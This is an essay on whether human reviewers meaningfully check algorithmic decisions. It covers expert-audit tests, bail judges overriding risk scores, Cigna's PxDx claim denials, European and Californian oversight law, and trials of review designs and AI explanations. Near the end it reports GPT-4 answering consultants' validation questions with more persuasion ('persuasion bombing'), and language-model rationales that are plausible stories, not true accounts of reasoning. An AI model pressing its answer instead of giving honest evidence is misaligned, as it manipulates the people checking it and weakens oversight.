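A hospital can't plant a false diagnosis in a real patient's file, but it often knows what later happened to its patients. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to use such records to test whether experts' decisions contain useful information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded inputs. For each case, the test uses the inputs available to the algorithm, the expert's decision and the outcome.

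The idea is that if two patients look identical to the algorithm and a doctor admits only one of them, she was responding to something the algorithm lacked, or her decision was partly arbitrary. If it was arbitrary, giving each patient the other's decision would do no harm on average. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pair the cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the experts' real decisions.
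3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate how often the swapped decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, counting a tie as half.

If swapping rarely does better, the experts probably know something that is not in the inputs.

Suppose a hospital has ten such pairs. In four of them, the doctors made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome, so a swap would not change the number of errors. In five, the doctors admitted the patient who needed care and sent the other home, so a swap would add two errors. In the last pair, they sent home the patient who needed care and admitted the other, so a swap would remove two errors.

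Only the six pairs that a swap affects matter, and there are 64 ways to swap or not swap them. One of these has fewer errors than the real arrangement, and six, including the real one, have the same number. Counting each tie as half, the equivalent of 4 arrangements out of 64, or about 6%, do better. The doctors seem to know something, but the result could still be luck.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They compared physicians' decisions about whom to admit with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as an error if the patient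 died or had to return within 30 days.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians clearly had information that the score did not include, although the score was more accurate overall. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical score inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. Chance would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 tries. The physicians probably learned some of this information by talking with patients. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score does not include them and the hospital's records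 may not list them.

In those 44 pairs, the physicians made 4 errors, where random swapping would have produced 44 on average. That is 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients, an advantage of two percentage points. The test gives strong evidence that the physicians have this knowledge, but they admitted so many people that they seldom had a chance to show it.

An institution could run the same test on a review gate by pairing cases with the same model output. Unlike a measurement of algorithmic sensitivity, the test checks whether anything useful besides the score influences the decision. A reviewer who approves everything would make the same decision on both cases in each pair, so no swap would change anything. A reviewer who overrides at random would do no better than the coin. A reviewer who passes may still lower accuracy, like a physician who knows about the blood thinners but admits far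 too many people.

Reviewers who fail the test may still have relevant knowledge, because the test detects only knowledge that affects decisions. A Polish caseworker might have known that a client needed training but let the profile stand to avoid writing a justification. Her log would look the same as that of a colleague who didn't know. If the office stopped requiring written justifications and the test then began to find extra information, that would suggest that the requirement had kept caseworkers from acting on what they knew.

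An admission can also affect the outcome used to judge it, as the hotline's investigations can. In the bleeding study, different specialists usually decided on urgent treatment, which reduces this problem, but Alur and colleagues list it as a general limitation. Pairing is also difficult for models with many inputs, because hardly any two families in Allegheny County would match on hundreds of facts.

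### Judges who override a risk score

Bail records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants with the same score, and 12 of those 80 miss court or face a new arrest. If she had released all 100, the number could have been anything from 12 to 32, depending on how the 20 she detained would have behaved.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to narrow that range. They studied 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool recommended release or detention, and 62 judges made the decisions. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, detaining 12% of the defendants the tool would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

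The court's shift system assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so they all saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so we know how almost all such defendants behave when released. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released, fitted a line and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for different scores to estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%, because there are no misconduct outcomes for defendants who weren't released.

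The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at telling who is dangerous.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The estimate for releasing everyone was 14.7%, so the group the judges released was slightly riskier than defendants as a whole.

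The other 10% of judges did better than the tool, and their overrides tended to reduce racial disparities. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and similar recorded characteristics. An auditor who had only the override rates could not have distinguished the best judges from the worst.

The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

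These results depend on the fitted line and on what counts as a good decision. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be for Virginia's sentencing judges, who could also weigh youth and blame. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes, or the estimated social cost of each offence. The judges also had little chance to learn about the defendants. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and usually asked the defendant nothing. Reviewers who hear a caller or examine a patient have more information.

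Experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict how well a judge performed. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, and judges who had one were less likely to be in the skilled group. Past results were more useful, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. Even with about 600 cases per judge, though, most individual estimates were too imprecise to grade a particular judge reliably. An office whose reviewers handle a few dozen cases a year could use such records to assess the group, but not to decide whose overrides to trust.

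## Investigations, court rulings and legal tests of real review

Journalists, campaigners and lawyers who suspect an office of rubber-stamping a computer's output rarely have outcome records for each reviewer, so they look at how long reviewers spend on a case, what information they can see and how much trouble it is to disagree. Courts and regulators rely on similar evidence, because most of the laws they apply describe reviewers' powers and conduct rather than their error rates.

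### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign the denial. PxDx doesn't make predictions, but the doctor's signature is still a human review step.

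In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches.

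Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. Cigna said in the filing that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said that the review happens only after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

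Nobody can read four pieces of information in 1.2 seconds, so if that average is right, the doctors either did not review the claims or judged many similar ones at once. A doctor might reasonably decide that a test is unnecessary for a certain diagnosis and deny 500 claims on that ground. She would be exercising judgment about the rule, but would miss any patient whose file contained a good reason for an exception. Whoever wrote the list may also have already made the judgment about the rule for her. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year.

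Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did decide because they used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' wording does not mean an algorithm can decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". State law also reserves denials based on medical necessity for competent, licensed professionals, and he thought that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

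At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling indicates what would not count as a doctor's decision, but not whether Cigna's doctors worked that way. Drozd also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that their bills had never gone through it, and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

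The case has not reached trial. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff in August 2026, which left two. Later that month the parties proposed a new timetable to the court in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would file their request to represent a wider class of patients by 29 October 2026, and the last papers on that request would be due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties are sharing witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. That evidence may show what the doctors had on their screens and how long they looked at it.

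### Reasons for saying no

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to migrants' records and recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the tool's documentation after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with large backlogs will be tempted to accept whatever the tool recommends.

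The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, records the Home Office's reply. The department said that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Staff who accept a recommendation still have to enter it in another system before any action follows. The Home Office also said that the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens settled in Britain.

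The regulator accepted the Home Office's description when deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. It did not decide whether the staff's review met data protection law. Privacy International raised that issue in *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed in August 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the group argues in the 94-page submission that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

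Both sides' descriptions could be accurate, because a manager can sincerely encourage rejections while the software makes them slow. Suppose a caseworker has 60 recommendations to review, and accepting one takes a minute while rejecting one and explaining why takes six. She can accept them all in an hour, but rejecting ten adds 50 minutes. The explanations help the tool's designers learn what went wrong, but if staff must explain only their rejections, the designers may hear about fewer errors. Polish job centres imposed the same unequal burden. In both cases, the design alone doesn't show how many bad recommendations staff accepted because of it.

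### When a signature removes a right

Since 2018, European law has applied different rules to decisions depending on whether human review is real or token. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must also include suitable safeguards.

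The EU's national regulators state in their 2018 guidelines that a company cannot escape the duties in Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Putting a person at the end of the process is not enough if that person routinely applies automated results without influencing them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

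In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. They expected Uber to prove that its staff had really made the decisions, which matters because drivers cannot see how staff handle their files.

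Even when the line between fully and partly automated decisions is well enforced, a person whose case got a modest amount of real review loses the special protections of Article 22. Yet both kinds of decision carry many of the same risks of discrimination, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe. People may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to minimise their own responsibility. Public Law Project (2023), a British legal charity, therefore proposed that safeguards should also apply where automation plays a significant role and a human reviews the result.

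In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The ruling narrowed a legal gap that would have left nobody obliged to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

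The ruling shifts the focus from the last person in the chain to the score's influence, which is hard to prove. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. That finding is a form of agreement rate, and lenders might have refused many of the same people without seeing the score. Algorithmic sensitivity would be better evidence. A court looking only at admission rates could easily have concluded that the American university's officers drew strongly on their model's score, but the experiment there found little sign of that.

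### Newer tests of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in welfare, credit, policing and migration. Providers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, override the result and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police and migration authorities.

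The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to these uses or products.

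Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can fully automate many more significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling when they judge this. Ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful.

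The ICO's existing guidance on AI, written before the Act, requires reviewers to weigh up a recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of other relevant factors. The regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated if they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its outputs, so agreement alone is not proof. The ICO is working with the government towards a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*.

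California's privacy agency adopted a test of human involvement in 2025. A person must know how to interpret the computer's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The test applies to businesses, but not government offices, and covers significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business that uses the output without this involvement must give people notice, access to information about the decision and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

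| Criterion | EU guidelines on Article 22 | EU AI Act | ICO guidance | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained, and able to understand the system's limits | Competent to reject the recommendation | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Can reject the recommendation | Can make or change the decision |
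| Time | No set minimum | No set minimum | No set minimum | No set minimum |
| Information | All relevant data | Enough to interpret the output correctly | All available inputs and other relevant factors | The output and any other relevant information |
| Actual consideration | Influences the result in practice | Stays aware of automation bias | Actively weighs the recommendation | Reviews and analyses the information |

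Competence and authority are the easiest criteria to document, with a licence and a job description. Cigna's medical directors were doctors with the power to refuse a denial, and the lawsuit is about the other three criteria. A fixed minimum review time would make little sense, since a doctor can confirm a duplicate bill at a glance but may need an hour for a rare disease. Time is still useful evidence, because a very short average can rule out the kind of review an institution describes. A long average is much weaker evidence, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

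A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. A qualified professional must make that decision and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A reviewer who sees only a procedure code and a diagnosis code could hardly comply, however long the review took.

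### Involvement that improves decisions

All four tests describe the reviewer and what she does, so a reviewer could meet them all and still make the results worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a formality or symbolic gesture. The paper does not interpret the law, so failing to meet its standard is not in itself illegal.

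The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city clearly influenced the results, as the guidelines on Article 22 require, but most of them made the results worse, so their oversight was not meaningful under the EDPS definition. Even a perfect reviewer fails that definition while the model makes no mistakes for her to correct, so an institution has to judge her over a longer period or test her with planted errors.

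The EDPS paper also lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of reviewers, including that automation doesn't affect human judgment and that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises it. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on who could enter a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool. The paper proposes that when staff rely this heavily on recommendations, organisations should presume the process is automated and put effective oversight in place.

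Reviewers may have less power to disagree with a model than organisations assume. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to question a complex system. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

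The remaining assumptions concern the system and how well people work with it. Designers may expect it to operate only in the conditions they planned for, or to hand unusual cases to a person. A welfare system that cannot recognise contradictory income records will process them like any others, so the reviewer never learns that the case needed her attention. People and machines also do not automatically make up for each other's weaknesses. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom the EDPS cites, warn that combining the two can produce a system as slow as a person and as inflexible as a machine.

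### Proof before adoption

Green argues that oversight requirements legitimize flawed tools and shift blame to reviewers. Green also concludes that more precise wording won't help if people generally can't do what these policies ask, because an agency can appoint a trained reviewer with full authority who still misses the errors.

He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency that couldn't show that its reviewers would catch errors couldn't rely on them as a safeguard, and might instead choose a better tool, change the review or drop the project.

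This fits the evidence better than a general rule for or against human review, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected some errors that most of the bail judges might have missed. But proof may take more data than an agency expects. Suppose an agency tests its reviewers on 200 past cases, ten of which the model got wrong. If the reviewers catch five of the errors, their catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. To improve accuracy, they would also have to change fewer than five of the 190 correct outputs to wrong ones. The agency could measure the catch rate more precisely by adding more known errors to the test, though reviewers may be more alert when errors are common.

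Delay can also do harm. In their child-protection trial, Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries among children whose social workers could consult a score. If an agency had waited years for conclusive proof that its reviewers improved on that score, some children might have been hurt in the meantime. A limited trial with a fixed end date would address most of Green's concern if someone had the power to stop it.

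### Reasons to keep a person anyway

One reason for human involvement that does not depend on accuracy is that people should be able to contest decisions that affect them. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, did so after Cigna used PxDx to refuse payment for a $350 blood test, which had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

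The second doctor had more information than a code and still defended the first decision. The outside reviewer had the file and did not work for Cigna, but few patients get that far. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and 5% of those patients appealed and won, appeals would correct 1,500 errors and leave 28,500. The right to appeal is valuable to patients who use it, but it is a poor substitute for catching errors before claims are denied.

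People may want an explanation even when the decision is right. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled for an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a formula or a long technical description would not be enough. A reviewer who has considered the file can explain the decision in terms of the case and respond to objections, while one who approved the score without reading anything else can only make up a reason afterwards.

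The argument from accountability is that somebody should have to answer for the use of public or corporate power. This justifies naming a responsible person, but less clearly justifies naming the reviewer. The official who bought the model, set the threshold and gave the reviewer 200 cases a day should answer for errors nobody could have caught at that speed. Green's approval process would at least put that official's reasons on record before anything went wrong.

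Letting people contest a decision or get an explanation also doesn't require a person to approve every output. European and British law both let organisations fully automate some decisions and provide human review afterwards to anyone who asks. In the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials, they could have spent 15 minutes on each of 400 appeals. Review on request suits a bill that an insurer can still pay seven months later, but it suits deportation and detention much less, because people who win their appeals cannot get back the time they spent detained.

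## Trials of changes to the review procedure

An insurer could have its doctors judge each claim before telling them that the software had rejected it. Researchers have tested this and several other changes to review procedures, though usually in other kinds of work. A change improves accuracy if it raises the catch rate enough to outweigh any rise in the false override rate. Many trials mainly report how often people follow the model, so a procedure can appear to succeed just by making people override the model more often, whether or not it is wrong.

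### Judging before seeing the output

If a reviewer records her judgment before seeing the software's output, at least that first judgment is independent of it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of two review procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could revise it. The researchers took the majority opinion of 10 to 13 expert radiologists as the correct answer.

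| | Flags shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a flagged finding | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. Each finding is either present or absent, so these rows give catch rates and false override rates. Judging first raised the catch rate from 62% to 66% and the false override rate from 4% to 6%. By the accuracy formula, these changes together improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings, and at that rate judging first would lower accuracy by 1.6 points. With so few participants, chance could explain both differences, so the trial is better evidence about agreement than about accuracy.

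The evidence of anchoring is clearest for findings near the 60% threshold. The AI's confidence is almost the same just above and just below it, but only findings above it are flagged. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that radiologists would report a finding by about 24 percentage points among those who saw the flags at once and by 11 points among those who had judged first.

However, radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's flags rarely changed them afterward. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Changing more would often have helped, since the AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step added no measurable time, as both groups averaged about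 190 seconds per image.

The order mattered less for findings that threatened the animal's life. Radiologists accepted 67% of those flags when they saw them immediately and 65% when they made their own judgment first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have been more careful with dangerous conditions regardless of what the screen showed.

Having staff judge each case before they see the model's prediction leaves a record of what they would have decided alone and how often the prediction changed their minds, even if this procedure doesn't improve decisions.

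### Making acceptance slower

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for anything that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these functions on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

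Some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Others saw the suggestion only after answering, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines these three designs.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Slower designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

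With the slower designs, people rejected 52% of the AI's wrong suggestions, up from 36%. But only 27% of their answers were right on the meals where the AI was wrong. With about ten ingredients to choose from, many people rejected one wrong answer and picked another. People with no AI did much better on the same meals.

Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so the slower designs must have reduced accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to about 67%. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, slowing people down would reduce overall accuracy by nearly four points.

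The three designs worked about equally well, so the trial doesn't show that asking for a first judgment is better than a simple delay. Participants found the slower designs more complex. The benefit varied with how much people enjoy mental effort, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be chance. Slowing prompts may therefore help least with reviewers who don't enjoy mental effort, even though those reviewers need them most.

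A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 outputs adds more than eight hours of waiting. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend such steps only for high-impact actions, which would limit the waiting and might keep people from getting used to the steps.

A more ambitious change is to withhold the recommendation and give the reviewer evidence for and against each option. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested such a system and found that people made no better decisions with it than with other AI support or with none. They also took longer than people who received only a recommendation.

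Advice can sometimes make people think harder even when nothing else prompts them to. In a study of treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, physicians saw AI advice in several forms. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that 158 physicians wrote comments, and seven of them felt the advice had made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case. Five of the seven had seen a single recommended treatment. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Others were frustrated by conflicting options with similar confidence scores, and 23 wanted to be told what to do rather than what to avoid. Seven comments are too few to show that advice makes physicians more careful, but they suggest that physicians can still think for themselves after seeing a single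 clear recommendation.

### Explanations

Designers add explanations so that reviewers can spot faulty reasoning. This works only if reviewers examine each explanation and can tell a bad one from a good one. If they treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, they will accept more of both the correct and incorrect outputs.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested people on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations of the AI's recommendations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

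A larger experiment, led from Harvard Business School, tested how explanations affect real decisions. MIT Solve runs competitions for projects with a social purpose and screens out weak entries before a fuller evaluation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a health equity competition, making 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw whether the language model GPT-4 would pass or reject the entry, and some also saw a written rationale.

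The effect of the rationale depended on why GPT-4 had rejected an entry. Some reasons were objective and could be checked against the application, while others were matters of opinion. The table shows what share of the entries GPT-4 rejected were also rejected by evaluators, with shares calculated from the published estimates.

| GPT-4's reason | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
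| Objective | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Subjective | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Adding a rationale to the recommendation made no clear difference to rejections for objective reasons. A recommendation alone raised rejections for subjective reasons by 20 percentage points, and one with a rationale raised them by 32. Experts reacted much as the other evaluators did.

More agreement with GPT-4 would be welcome if GPT-4 had been right, but the team's estimates of decision quality have changed between versions of the study. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that both AI groups did better than people alone and that the rationales brought no further gain. An abstract for a November 2026 TECHNIS webinar says that recommendations without rationales improved evaluators' choices, judged against the decisions of an independent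 expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest version as finding that recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that the panel would have advanced and to make fewer "productive overrides", meaning correct rejections of GPT-4's advice, so on that analysis they lowered the catch rate. However, the panel's choices are also opinions, and nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

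A likely reason is that people read the explanation instead of the file. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which explanations drew users' attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on. Users liked the explanations, but accepted as many suggestions as before and were no more confident.

A language model's rationale may also reveal little about how the model reached its answer, even when a reviewer finds no fault in it. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generated its rationales the same way it generated its verdicts, so they are plausible stories rather than reports of its reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) makes a similar point about the step-by-step reasoning that newer models display.

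Trials from 2026 found that explanations written by language models do little for accuracy, but the evidence that they do harm is weaker. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions without substantially changing their accuracy, however persuasive the text was. In an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when they saw an explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. However, SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the researchers' revised analysis found no significant difference in error recovery among the four kinds of support they tested (p = 0.055). The researchers also dropped the phrase "persuasion paradox" from their paper's title.

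*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles, mostly about older kinds of model. Among 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly compared with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this small average gain may be an overestimate.

Some explanations raise the override rate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and others in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender rather than facts relevant to the task. The participants suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

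Reviewers may also choose not to see explanations of a model's predictions. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that makes explanations available and bases staff pay on loan repayment could easily get the same result.

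Explanations can still help if they make an answer easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes Stanford researchers' argument that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so making checking easier should reduce errors from over-reliance. The MIT Solve results partly fit this argument. When evaluators had a rationale to compare with the application, those who clicked around more were more likely to override objective rejections, but they may have clicked more because they already disagreed. In another study, reported by Digital Health Insights, language-model explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which can help them recognize when to ask a colleague.

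Kasneci and Kasneci propose that systems show the exact passages that support each claim, separately from the model's inferences. A reviewer can then compare a sentence with its source in seconds, which she can't do if she sees only a smooth summary.

Asking a model to justify its answers is a poor way to check them. MIT Sloan reports on 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious clothing company's brands to invest in. When they questioned GPT-4 to validate its answers, it responded with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". The consultants questioned it as a careful reviewer would question a human colleague, but its replies were not independent evidence because they came from the system being checked.

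### Hidden rankings and blind second reviews

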